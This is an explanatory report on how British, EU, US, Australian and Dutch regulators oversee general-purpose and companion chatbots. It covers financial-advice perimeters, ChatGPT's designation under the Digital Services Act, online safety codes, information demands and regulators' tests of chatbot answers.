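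Only 16% of people who did at least one financial task, such as budgeting or investing, used AI to help. The share was 20% among those reviewing investments and 17% among those managing debt, but 7% among those dealing with bills and subscriptions. Most AI users wanted explanations, summaries and comparisons, but about a quarter of those who used AI for financial services had uploaded personal data or documents. A chatbot can use those documents to tailor its answer, which moves these cases towards the last row of the pension table.

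Among AI users, 75% trusted AI to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. Forty percent of respondents knew that there was no formal route to redress if advice from a general chatbot went wrong. The rest either did not know or believed that protections existed.

Yonder also asked people about products that do not yet exist as described. Some 36% said they would definitely or probably use AI that makes recommendations, 30% would use AI that acts after asking permission each time, and 20% would use AI that acts alone within limits they had set. Answers about hypothetical products are weaker evidence than the figures on current use. The online panel may also lean towards people comfortable with technology, despite quotas for internet ability.

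Mills found the regulatory perimeter broadly sound. He saw no sign that technology firms wanted to make financial services a core business. But he thought that general-purpose tools were gaining influence over people's decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity, and that subscriptions, referral fees and paid placement could blur that perimeter further. Regulated firms complained that they could not match chatbots. Under a new regime called targeted support, these firms can make recommendations designed for groups of similar customers, whereas a chatbot can tailor its reply to one person.

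Mills thinks the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime work well while AI advises and people decide, but less well as AI begins to act. A customer who agreed once to let software manage her savings may not have understood the thousands of small decisions that follow. The responsible executive may struggle to show that they took reasonable steps if an outside supplier keeps changing the model.

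His seven recommendations ask the FCA to consider:

1. securing and adapting the perimeter, starting with a review of general-purpose models outside it
2. coordinating more closely with other authorities at home and abroad
3. monitoring the move to autonomous AI and clarifying how existing duties apply to it
4. expanding its AI Lab so that it can assess models for itself
5. setting standards for AI agents that act for customers, covering identity, authority and liability
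6. using AI in its own supervision, with people still making the decisions
7. helping to create a free, public-interest AI service for financial guidance

For the first of these, Mills proposed a review within three to six months (between early October 2026 and early January 2027). The review would cover how people use chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how the tests for advice, promotion and being in business apply to a conversation. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or leave things as they are. In the longer term, Mills wanted the FCA to seek new powers.

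### The FCA's response by December 2026

On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. EconoTimes does not identify the seventh. Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when they produce financial information or advice, but set no deadline. The FCA can do little more than request these disclaimers if the tools are outside its remit.

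Rusu also said the answer on the perimeter was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clear", as quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). That seems to set aside, at least for now, Mills's idea of asking for new powers.

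On 24 July the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI to help them invest, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. The 80% figure is far higher than Yonder's 20%, largely because the FCA surveyed young people who were already interested in investing.

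The FCA published examples of AI practice for firms inside the perimeter. The examples cover testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption. They add no requirements, consistent with Rusu's April promise of "no new rules", recorded in CMS's *FCA* (2026). Rusu also promised to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents, and said that reports of major incidents should include serious AI failures and near misses. By early December, with about a month left in Mills's timetable, the FCA had apparently not published the perimeter review.

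### How accurate the answers are

The case for intervening depends partly on how often chatbots get money questions wrong, and there is little public evidence on that. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Perplexity scored highest with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI scored lowest with 55%. Experts at Which? marked the answers for usefulness and other qualities as well as accuracy, so these scores are not error rates, and only some of the questions concerned money. One of those was how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The limit was £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the figure.

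*FinanceBench* (Islam and colleagues, 2023) measured errors more directly, using 150 questions about companies' financial filings. GPT-4 Turbo answered 19% correctly when it had to search a shared store of filings, and 85% when it was given the relevant pages. The model is long out of date, and few pension savers read company filings. The gap between the scores still matters because a bank can give a model its own product documents, while a general chatbot often has to find the right document first.

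Debt advisers told Mills that some of their clients had first asked a general chatbot and received incorrect information, and that the advisers then had to guide them back to safer choices. Mills notes that false information can keep influencing people's decisions even after someone corrects it. The advisers' accounts show that harm happens but not how often, because people whom a chatbot helped have less reason to visit a debt adviser.

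### Warnings and duties in other countries

Like the FCA, regulators elsewhere have mostly warned consumers and reminded firms of existing duties. The European Securities and Markets Authority told investment firms in May 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In March 2025 it cautioned consumers against relying on public AI tools for investment decisions.

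In January 2024, the SEC's investor education office, US state regulators and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, issued a joint alert. It was mainly about fraud, but the regulators also told people not to rely solely on AI-generated information when investing. In June, FINRA reminded its members that its rules apply to generative AI, including tools they buy from others.

In November 2024, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission classed the use of language models to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. It told licensed firms to have a person check the output for accuracy before it reaches the client. This requirement applies to a Hong Kong broker's chatbot but not to a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same advice. A year later, Singapore's monetary authority proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions.

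### Whether to extend the perimeter

Someone who moves their pension on a general chatbot's recommendation and loses a valuable guarantee cannot take the chatbot's provider to the ombudsman. Extending the regulatory perimeter to include such chatbots could give them that right, and would put chatbots and banks under similar rules. It would also give providers a reason to improve their financial answers, which a disclaimer does not.

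A company that had to check suitability and handle complaints for every recommendation could well make its chatbot refuse any question that names a product. Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, so for most people the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, a relative or nothing. Doing nothing can also cost people money, since by Mills's figure £300 billion is sitting in low-interest accounts.

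This objection is somewhat weaker than it looks, because chatbots are not yet reaching many of the people whom the advice gap hurts most. People who use AI for their finances tend to be younger, in work and better paid, while those who told Yonder that nothing would persuade them to use it were generally older and poorer. Britain also has free public guidance on pensions and debt, although the guidance doesn't tell people which pension to choose.

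Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can bring a specific activity under FCA rules without making every business that does it seek authorisation. It could start with chatbots whose operators are paid for steering users to a product and agents that move customers' money, where the risk of harm is high and users would lose little free explanation. The cases in the first three rows of the pension table would stay unregulated. The fifth would remain difficult, because a recommendation can be personal and wrong even if nobody paid for it.

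Mills also suggests that, as AI improves and makes fewer errors, the FCA could narrow the gap by rethinking targeted support so that authorised firms can use it to give more individual help. The woman could then ask her bank instead and keep her right to complain, so she would lose less if general chatbots faced stricter rules.

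## Deciding whether online safety law covers a chatbot

Legislators wrote online safety laws for services where people see what others have posted and for services that search the web. A private conversation with a language model may fit neither description, since no other user wrote the replies and the model may not have searched the web. If a 15-year-old girl asks a chatbot every night how to eat less and hide it from her parents, an online safety regulator's power over the replies can depend on how the chatbot produced them and on what else the service does.

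### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's online safety law. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, and the only other services in the category were Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. ChatGPT already had to meet the DSA's general duties for search engines. Designation adds heavier duties for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

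The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results in any format. Because any format qualifies, a summary can count as a search result just as a list of links does, as Il Sole 24 Ore points out. The European Commission's published reasoning takes up two sentences of a press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The Commission argues that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) adds in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically determines when a question needs the live web.

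The other available label was "very large online platform", which the Commission gave to Reddit and Roblox on the same day because their users spread material to the public. A model's private replies do not fit that description well. The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) suggests a further reason. Platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, so calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that OpenAI merely hosts what its own model writes. This would have been a sensible reason, but the Commission did not give it in its announcement.

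The label also depends on where a company puts its chatbot. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). X was already a designated platform, so the Commission could investigate Grok there without designating it separately.

### Counting the users

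The Commission relies on companies' own numbers. OpenAI publishes an average user count for each six-month period. According to PYMNTS, a spokesperson confirmed in 2025 that it includes only people who use ChatGPT to search. The early figures below come from Search Engine Land and Euronews (2025). The March 2026 figure comes from PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), and the latest comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

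| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the 45 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | about 120 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

OpenAI does not publish an EU figure for ChatGPT as a whole, but its search figures set a minimum of 185.6 million monthly EU users by September 2026, since everyone who searches with ChatGPT is also a ChatGPT user. The worldwide figure is less useful. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reports that ChatGPT had passed one billion weekly users by August. The EU has between 5% and 6% of the world's people, so its proportional share would be 50 to 60 million users. That is clearly too low, partly because more people use a service over a month than over a week, and presumably also because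 Europeans use ChatGPT more than the world average.

For ChatGPT in 2026, counting only search users leads to the same result as counting all users, but in March 2025 it probably did not. The search count was then 3.7 million below the threshold, so the full count would have crossed it if just 3.7 million more Europeans a month had used ChatGPT without searching.

The choice of count matters more for other chatbots. One with 100 million monthly EU users and no web search has a search count of zero, so it can't be a very large search engine. If it added search and 40% of its users received at least one searched answer each month, the count would be 40 million, still too few. At 45% the Commission could designate it. Since the model decides when to search, a provider near the threshold could stay below it by making the model search less often, though its answers about current events would be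 somewhat worse.

Under the DSA, the Commission normally counts only users of the part of a service that fits the legal definition. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp based on the 51.7 million users of Channels, the app's public broadcasting feature, and did not count private messaging. It can also end a designation when a service shrinks, as it did with the adult site Stripchat in 2025.

### What OpenAI must do

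The heavier duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission gives the deadline as January 2027, so they did not yet apply in early December 2026. OpenAI must then:

- assess and reduce systemic risks from its service, including risks from illegal content and risks to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security
- pay for an independent audit every year
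- give vetted researchers access to data
- offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling the user
- publish a searchable record of the advertisements it runs
- report on content moderation twice a year

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. It supervises ChatGPT together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's EU establishment is in Dublin. OpenAI did not contest the label, according to Olaizola Rosenblat. A spokesperson said the company was preparing to meet the extra requirements (*ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, The Irish Times, 2026).

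Some of the duties are awkward to apply to a conversation, such as the duty to offer an option without profiling. On a video site, that option might be a feed in date order. ChatGPT users can turn off the memory that carries details from one chat to the next, but within a single chat the model still uses whatever the person has revealed about their job, health or politics. Olaizola Rosenblat doubts that anyone yet knows what the duty requires within a chat.

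Advertising raises a similar problem. A week before the designation, OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT across 31 European markets, and advertisers can describe the conversations in which they want to appear. The public record must include the main criteria used to aim an advert at "particular groups". OpenAI could argue that these descriptions concern conversations, not groups of people. If that argument succeeded, the public would not learn whether a seller of diet pills had asked to appear beside the girl's questions. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to reject the argument in guidelines.

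### Whether the conversation is covered

According to The Next Web, Politico's reporters understood the designation to be narrow. It would cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election, but might not cover a discussion of whom to vote for. On that reading, the designation would cover the girl's conversation only when ChatGPT searches. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, said that the chatbot's own risks, such as emotional dependency and addictive design, fall outside the law's strongest obligations.

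In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) read the decision more broadly. It does not appear to split ChatGPT into parts, and OpenAI must assess risks from the design of its service and its "related systems", which they think arguably include the chat function. Even if they don't, they argue, the Commission could still examine how the model's training and design affect the information that users receive.

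The Commission's press release gives this wider reading some support, because in it the Commission claims powers to investigate the functions behind the service and "any related system". The wider reading also makes practical sense, since the same model writes replies with and without search, often in one conversation, and OpenAI could hardly assess the risk to minors from one kind while ignoring the other. But a court might take the narrower view, particularly as only searches counted towards the threshold. The Commission had still not published the full decision in early September, but its first formal questions to OpenAI should show how broadly it intends to apply the law.

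### Ofcom's reading of the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has no category for chatbots either. Ofcom explained how it reads the Act in an open letter to companies in November 2024 and in later guidance. A chatbot can come under the Act in three ways:

- **Users can come across each other's material.** This includes group chats with a chatbot, and characters that one user creates and others talk to. The Act treats such a character's replies as user-generated content.
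- **The chatbot searches more than one website or database.** This makes it a search service. The test is easier to meet than the EU's, which requires a search of, in principle, all websites.
- **The chatbot can generate pornographic images or video.** Its provider must then use highly effective age checks. This part of the Act does not cover pornography that consists only of text.

The Act covers a chatbot that does any of these things, even a small one, because the basic duties have no minimum number of users. It does not cover other chatbots, regardless of how many people use them or what answers they give. The table shows how both laws apply to the girl's questions about eating.

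| Where the reply comes from | EU: heavier DSA duties | UK: Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that searched the web | Yes, if it has 45 million monthly search users | Yes, at any size |
| The same chatbot, without searching | Disputed | Probably not |
| A character that another user made and published | Only if the service is a platform with 45 million monthly users | Yes, at any size |
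| A companion app with only private chats and no search | No | No, unless it can make pornographic images or video, and then only for age checks |

The last row is the most troubling because companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, encourage long, intimate conversations in which a child might ask such things.

Ministers accepted that there was a gap, and in February 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. The Crime and Policing Bill, which became law that spring, gave ministers the power to amend the Act by regulations. They can therefore extend it without another bill, but the power places no duty on any chatbot until they use it.

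Even a full extension of the illegal content duties might not help the girl. Encouraging serious self-harm is a crime in Britain, but much advice on extreme dieting is legal. The Act deals with such legal material through separate child protection duties, which require services within its scope to keep content that promotes eating disorders away from children. A companion app subject only to the illegal content duties could keep giving her diet tips.

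### Australia's codes for AI companions

Australia has rules that directly cover AI companions. Under its Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies draft codes and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, decides whether to register them. A registered code binds every company in that part of the industry, including those that didn't help write it. In September 2025 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered codes that cover companion chatbots, and they took effect on 9 March 2026.

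Companies whose chatbots can produce sexually explicit material, or material about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must stop children from having such conversations, if necessary by checking users' ages. The duty depends on what the chatbot can produce, not on whether another user wrote the reply or the model searched the web, so it covers the private companion app in the last row of the table.

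The commissioner can direct a company to comply with a code, and a company that ignores the direction risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Inman Grant had used related powers before the companion codes took effect. In October 2025 her office demanded information from four companies that offer companion chatbots. In September she had formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services Australians had used to make fake sexual images of schoolchildren, and by late November the company had blocked access from Australia. That case arose under an earlier industry standard, and it is easier to identify a service that exists to make nude images than to show that a companion's age checks are too weak.

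The codes are precise about content, which makes them easier to enforce but limits what they cover. A companion chatbot that makes a lonely child dependent on it would seem to comply if it never mentions sex, self-harm or food.

### A duty that depends on the service and its size

The EU's duty to assess systemic risk covers much more than a list of forbidden topics, and more than most of the sector rules for medicine and finance. Unlike the FDA, the Commission need not prove that OpenAI intended a medical use, because the DSA lists physical well-being as a risk whatever OpenAI says ChatGPT is for. The duty could also cover bad pension advice, since the fundamental rights on the list include consumer protection. But OpenAI would have to look for patterns across millions of users. The DSA does not set a standard of accuracy for individual answers or entitle a person who lost a pension guarantee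 to compensation.

The duty applies to ChatGPT, not to the model behind it. If OpenAI sells access to the same model to a companion app with two million users, neither company has to assess that app's systemic risks under the DSA's heavier rules. If OpenAI retrained the model to recognise signs of an eating disorder in ChatGPT users, the app's users could benefit too, but they would not benefit from a filter or age check that OpenAI added only to ChatGPT.

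The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess the systemic risks those models pose, but the risks singled out are mainly biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Politico that the guidance focuses more on "so-called existential risks" than on fundamental rights. Before ChatGPT's designation under the DSA, Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface suggested, in BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), that the law could widen what OpenAI has to consider. That would help with ChatGPT, but not with a smaller service built on the same model.

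The process is also slow. The Commission took almost a year to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI reported 120 million users. A fine can take even longer. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case. Researchers' access to data may produce evidence sooner, if they and OpenAI can agree on how to study private conversations without exposing the people in them.

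A size threshold makes sense for social networks, where a harmful post does more damage as more people see it. It fits chatbots less well, because a model can harm someone in a conversation that nobody else reads. An app with 100,000 lonely teenagers could be more dangerous to each of them than ChatGPT is to its average user, but the heavier duties would not apply unless it had 450 times as many users and a different legal classification.

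## Finding out what a chatbot does

Once a regulator decides it has power over a chatbot, it has to find out how the chatbot behaves. Suppose an online safety regulator suspects that a companion app gives dieting tips to 15-year-olds. It can read the app's terms of service, order the company to describe its safeguards, or open an account as a 15-year-old and ask for dieting tips. These methods produce different kinds of evidence, some more useful in court than others.

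| Method | What it reveals | Time needed | Use in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published documents | What the company says the product does and forbids | Hours or days | Good evidence of what the company promised, weak evidence of what the chatbot does |
| Compulsory study | Internal tests, decisions and user figures from several companies | Weeks for the answers, sometimes years for a report | Can prompt a case, but investigators may have to ask again |
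| Information demand in a case | Records about a suspected breach | Weeks, or longer if the company resists | Direct; this is its purpose |
| The regulator's own test | What the chatbot tells users, but not why | Days or weeks | Good, if the regulator kept records and some law covers the behaviour |
| Supervised trial | How one product performs in realistic conditions | About a year | Little, because companies volunteer and often run the tests themselves |

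Published documents are easy to obtain, but they can mislead in ways that only become clear when someone tries the chatbot. For example, chatbot providers had announced measures to stop their products giving voting advice, but these measures often fail, according to *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

### The American study of companion chatbots

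On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened a study of how chatbots that act as companions affect children and teenagers. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so it did not need to suspect any of the companies of breaking the law. Its demands for testimony from AI executives in October 2026, by contrast, were part of a consumer protection investigation.

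The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to reply and required a company official to swear to the answers. The questions go back to January 2022. Among other things, the FTC wanted to know:

- how many people in each age group used the product each month, and how long their chats lasted
- how the company makes money from the chatbot, and whether it links income to time spent chatting
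- which characters were most popular with each age group
- who developed the underlying model and how the company tested the product before release
- which safeguards the company considered, and why it rejected any that it did not adopt
- how it decided whether to allow sexual conversations, with statistics on those involving minors

A company's records could show that it considered a safeguard and rejected it, which no outside test could reveal. They could also show that the company knew about a risk, which might matter a great deal in a later case.

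The order covers only information that the company holds or controls. If a company cannot fully answer a question, perhaps because its chatbot runs on someone else's model, it has 14 days to tell the FTC and name who has the missing information.

The public will see less than the FTC does, because the agency reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. A parent could learn from such a report how companies generally test their chatbots, but perhaps not how the maker of their child's chatbot tests it. The FTC gave no publication date when it opened the study. Its earlier study of social media and video companies, under the same power, took nearly four years, from December 2020 to September 2024, and companies replace the models behind their chatbots far more often than that.

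### Australia's notices to four companion apps

Australia's eSafety Commissioner put similar questions to smaller companies. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, asking about their practices from July to September. Companies that ignored a notice could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*. eSafety published its findings on 23 March 2026 and attributed many of the answers to named companies.

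The table draws on eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026).

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated to it | None |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No, according to eSafety | No | No, and it did not look for it |
| Checked the chatbot's replies for self-harm material | Yes | On models it hosted itself | On some models | No |
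| Change by March 2026 | Age checks, and no open-ended chat for Australian under-18s | No free access in Australia | Age checks made or planned | Withdrew from Australia |

None of the four services had robust age checks during the period. eSafety's definition of self-harm includes encouraging eating disorders, so if a 15-year-old had asked Chub AI how to hide a diet, no filter would have checked her messages or its replies.

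eSafety did not test any of these answers, and in places it shows. It found that Chai did not direct users to help, but Chai had told it that a separate model answered messages about self-harm with "resources and de-escalation". A few dozen trial conversations might have settled the point. The report also gives Nomi's figures in two incompatible ways: the main text has the company failing to check replies for self-harm on 17% of its models, while the description of a chart puts the share at 83%.

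When eSafety asked companies how often their safety tools made mistakes, some did not know. Chub AI had no figures, and Nomi no longer recorded them. Chai rated its error rates as high, medium or low, and Character.AI said it used other measures. A regulator can compel a company to hand over measurements only if the company has made them.

The choice of companies also left out most of the conversations that worried eSafety, because the four notices covered none of the general assistants that children were using. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI companion or a general assistant, but only 8% had ever used a companion. Just over half of the 79%, or about 43% of all the children, had used one for purposes such as talking about their feelings or getting advice on their health. At least a third of the children had therefore used a general assistant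 in this way without ever trying a companion app.

It is hard to tell how much difference the notices themselves made. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October, when eSafety was in contact with companies about its expectations but had not yet sent the formal notices. Chai said it had ended free access by 8 March 2026, the day before Australia's new codes for companion chatbots took effect. The codes may well have had more influence, since companies can be fined for breaching them. The notices concern the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, which are not themselves enforceable in court, although eSafety uses companies' answers when it enforces the codes.

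### The Dutch test of voting advice

The Dutch authority tested chatbots as a user would. Besides enforcing data protection law, it coordinates the oversight of algorithms in the Netherlands. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, which is made by the French company Mistral.

The authority used political statements from two established online voting tools, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build profiles of imaginary voters whose views matched a particular party's. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report in *Fact check* that there were 200 profiles for each party in parliament. The authority asked each chatbot for the three best parties for each profile, then checked whether the advice fitted the party the profile was based on.

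Chatbots asked for Dutch voting advice put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the split at 30% for the PVV and 25% for the alliance. If the chatbots had matched every voter profile to its own party, these two of the roughly 15 parties would have come first in about 13% of cases. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats or the farmers' party BBB first, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly.

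This is strong evidence of a distortion, because the authority knew the right answer for each profile, but it is weaker evidence of what happened to real voters. Few people hold one party's views on every issue, and someone who types "I'm worried about rent, who should I vote for?" gives a chatbot much less information than a full set of answers to a voting tool would. The headline figure also counts only first choices, so it does not distinguish a chatbot that ranked the right party second from one that left it out.

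The results also varied widely between chatbots, which the average doesn't show. In one chatbot, the two parties came first more than 80% of the time. If each chatbot answered equally often, the other three must have averaged a little under half. A voter choosing between chatbots, or a regulator planning to act against one, would want to know the result for each.

The test could not show why the chatbots answered as they did. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that neither the authority nor the public could work out exactly why a chatbot gives a certain answer. He suggested that the models pick a party that looks like a safe choice for one side of the political spectrum. Confirming that would require access to the models or to the providers' research.

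The test results came out eight days before the vote. The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on providers to prevent such use, but did not order them to. It argued that AI systems giving voting advice should meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The test also helped prompt talks with language-model companies, which a minister later reported to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

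According to the company blog Beeble, the authority ran a similar test before the 2026 municipal elections, adding Claude to the four earlier chatbots. If the report is right, the weakness remained. Fewer than 1% of recommendations reportedly named a specific local party, although such parties often win a large share of the vote.

### Supervised trials in Britain

Two British regulators invite companies to try out AI products under their supervision. One of them, the MHRA, which regulates medical devices, runs the AI Airlock, which began as a pilot in April 2024. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* records 40 applications to the pilot, of which five went ahead and four finished. One pilot product was a language-model tool from Automedica that gives clinicians guidelines during a consultation.

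The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with seven products chosen from 51 applications. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) shows that only three were tested beyond simulation workshops, in which experts discuss how the rules would apply to a product. The other four, including a conversational weight-loss assistant from Numan, had only workshops.

The most useful results for chatbots came from TORTUS, a tool that uses a language model to write up medical consultations. Its maker wanted to know when the tool goes beyond recording what was said and influences clinical decisions. Active safeguards reduced the share of real-world notes containing output outside the tool's intended purpose from about 39% to 20%.

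One of those safeguards, designed to stop people from manipulating the model with hostile instructions, worked well in a controlled test but had no significant effect in real use, because the clinicians were not trying to manipulate the model. A regulator that relied on the controlled test would have overestimated the safeguard's value. The TORTUS results also give reason to be sceptical of disclaimers, which do not stop a model from producing medical advice.

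Participants in Numan's workshop thought that several features, each low-risk, could together turn a wellness product into a medical device. They considered a combination that included health measurements reviewed by clinicians, long-term memory and advice tailored to a condition. General chatbots have been gaining features like these, as ChatGPT Health shows.

The Airlock has tested only products with a defined medical or wellness use, not a general-purpose chatbot. Its results are also not independent. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* explains that the MHRA helped to shape the questions and advised on methods, but the participants carried out all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results. Companies have an obvious interest in making their own products look good, though TORTUS's maker did produce some unflattering numbers.

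So far the Airlock has led to recommendations but no new rules. The MHRA proposes to update its guidance on intended purpose and on when software counts as a device, and to write guidance on changes that makers plan in advance. It also wants health services and developers to agree on who is accountable for products that fall outside device law. The findings inform a national commission on AI in healthcare, which advises the MHRA on a new framework.

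The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme is for financial firms with a working prototype they expect to launch soon. Seven firms joined in October 2025, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Their projects included tools for resolving debts, handling complaints and giving financial advice, according to the FCA (2025). Eight more, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Some are trying out AI agents that make payments, or AI that provides targeted support with investments.

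None of the 15 places went to a company offering a general-purpose chatbot. The FCA can watch how a bank adapts a model for its customers, but it cannot learn from the scheme how the same model answers people who ask it directly about their pensions. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, more than a year after the first firms joined. Until then, outsiders cannot judge whether the trials made any product safer.

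### Staff and money

Testing requires people who understand the models, and regulators often have to find them outside their own staff. The FCA uses a London company, Advai, as technical partner for its trials. The MHRA draws on a committee that includes academics and AI specialists. The MHRA's budget for the Airlock is becoming more predictable, because the health department has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026.

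In February 2024 the British government promised £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI. An equal split among the 13 regulators that Computer Weekly later counted would give each less than £800,000. The Dutch authority has asked its government to invest in supervisors' capacity, without naming a sum. It partly blames the funding of supervision for delays in implementing the AI Act. Between summer 2025 and the following winter, it downgraded its rating of the country's supervisory powers and frameworks from "needs attention" to "insufficient progress".

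Staff shortages affect how regulators investigate chatbots. Sending a questionnaire to four companies takes fewer engineers than testing all their models, which may be one reason regulators so often rely on what companies tell them. The EU's AI Office has the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself, but it also needs staff who can carry out the evaluations.

### Why a result can be out of date when it appears

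A provider can change a chatbot without changing its name. It may replace the underlying model, rewrite the standing instructions, adjust a filter or let the chatbot search more websites. Users may not notice, and a deployer that rents the model may not either. Participants in the Airlock reported that changes in other companies' models were hard to trace to any particular event. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) warns that the behaviour of products built on language models can shift significantly even when nobody has explicitly changed the design.

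The Australian findings were partly out of date when they were published, which made them less useful to parents choosing an app. They described the third quarter of 2025, but by March 2026 one of the four apps was no longer available in Australia, another had ended free access and a third no longer offered open-ended chat to children.

The age of a test matters less when a regulator is considering a fine. If a chatbot gave a child instructions for self-harm, a later update does not undo any breach of the law. To show what happened, the regulator needs a saved copy of the conversation, with the date, the account's settings and, if possible, the version of the model. One conversation may still not be enough, because a model's answers vary. A regulator that asks the same question a hundred times can report how often the harmful answer appears.

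To know whether a product is currently safe, a regulator has to repeat its test or have the maker do so, as the FDA is considering for medical devices. The Dutch method is well suited to repeated testing because the authority can put the same profiles to each new version and compare the results, though it would have to update the parties' positions before each election. Supervised trials are harder to repeat because they need patients or customers as well as software.

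## Deciding which data protection authority may act, and how fast

A regulator may have good evidence about a chatbot but not be the right one to act on it. Every EU country applies the same data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but each has its own authority to enforce it. A chatbot run from California reaches people in all of these countries.

### One lead authority for cross-border cases

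Which authority takes a case depends on where the company is established. If a company has offices in several EU countries, the lead authority is the one in the country of its main establishment. If it has a single EU establishment but its use of data substantially affects people in more than one country, the authority in the country of that establishment leads. An establishment has to be a real and lasting presence, so registering a company is not enough. Many American technology companies have their main EU establishment in Dublin, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) the lead authority for much of the industry.

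The lead authority must take due account of the views of the other authorities concerned, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*. If one of them raises a reasoned objection to a draft decision, the lead authority must either amend the draft or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities sit. This arrangement is called the "one-stop shop" because the company deals with one regulator.

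A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can investigate and fine it over the data of people in its own country. OpenAI was in this position when it released ChatGPT.

Where there is a lead authority, the others can still act in a few situations:

- **Urgent cases.** An authority can take provisional measures to protect people in its own country, for up to three months.
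- **Local cases.** An authority can handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its country, or that substantially affects only people there. The lead authority can still choose to take it over.
- **Cases the lead authority declines.**

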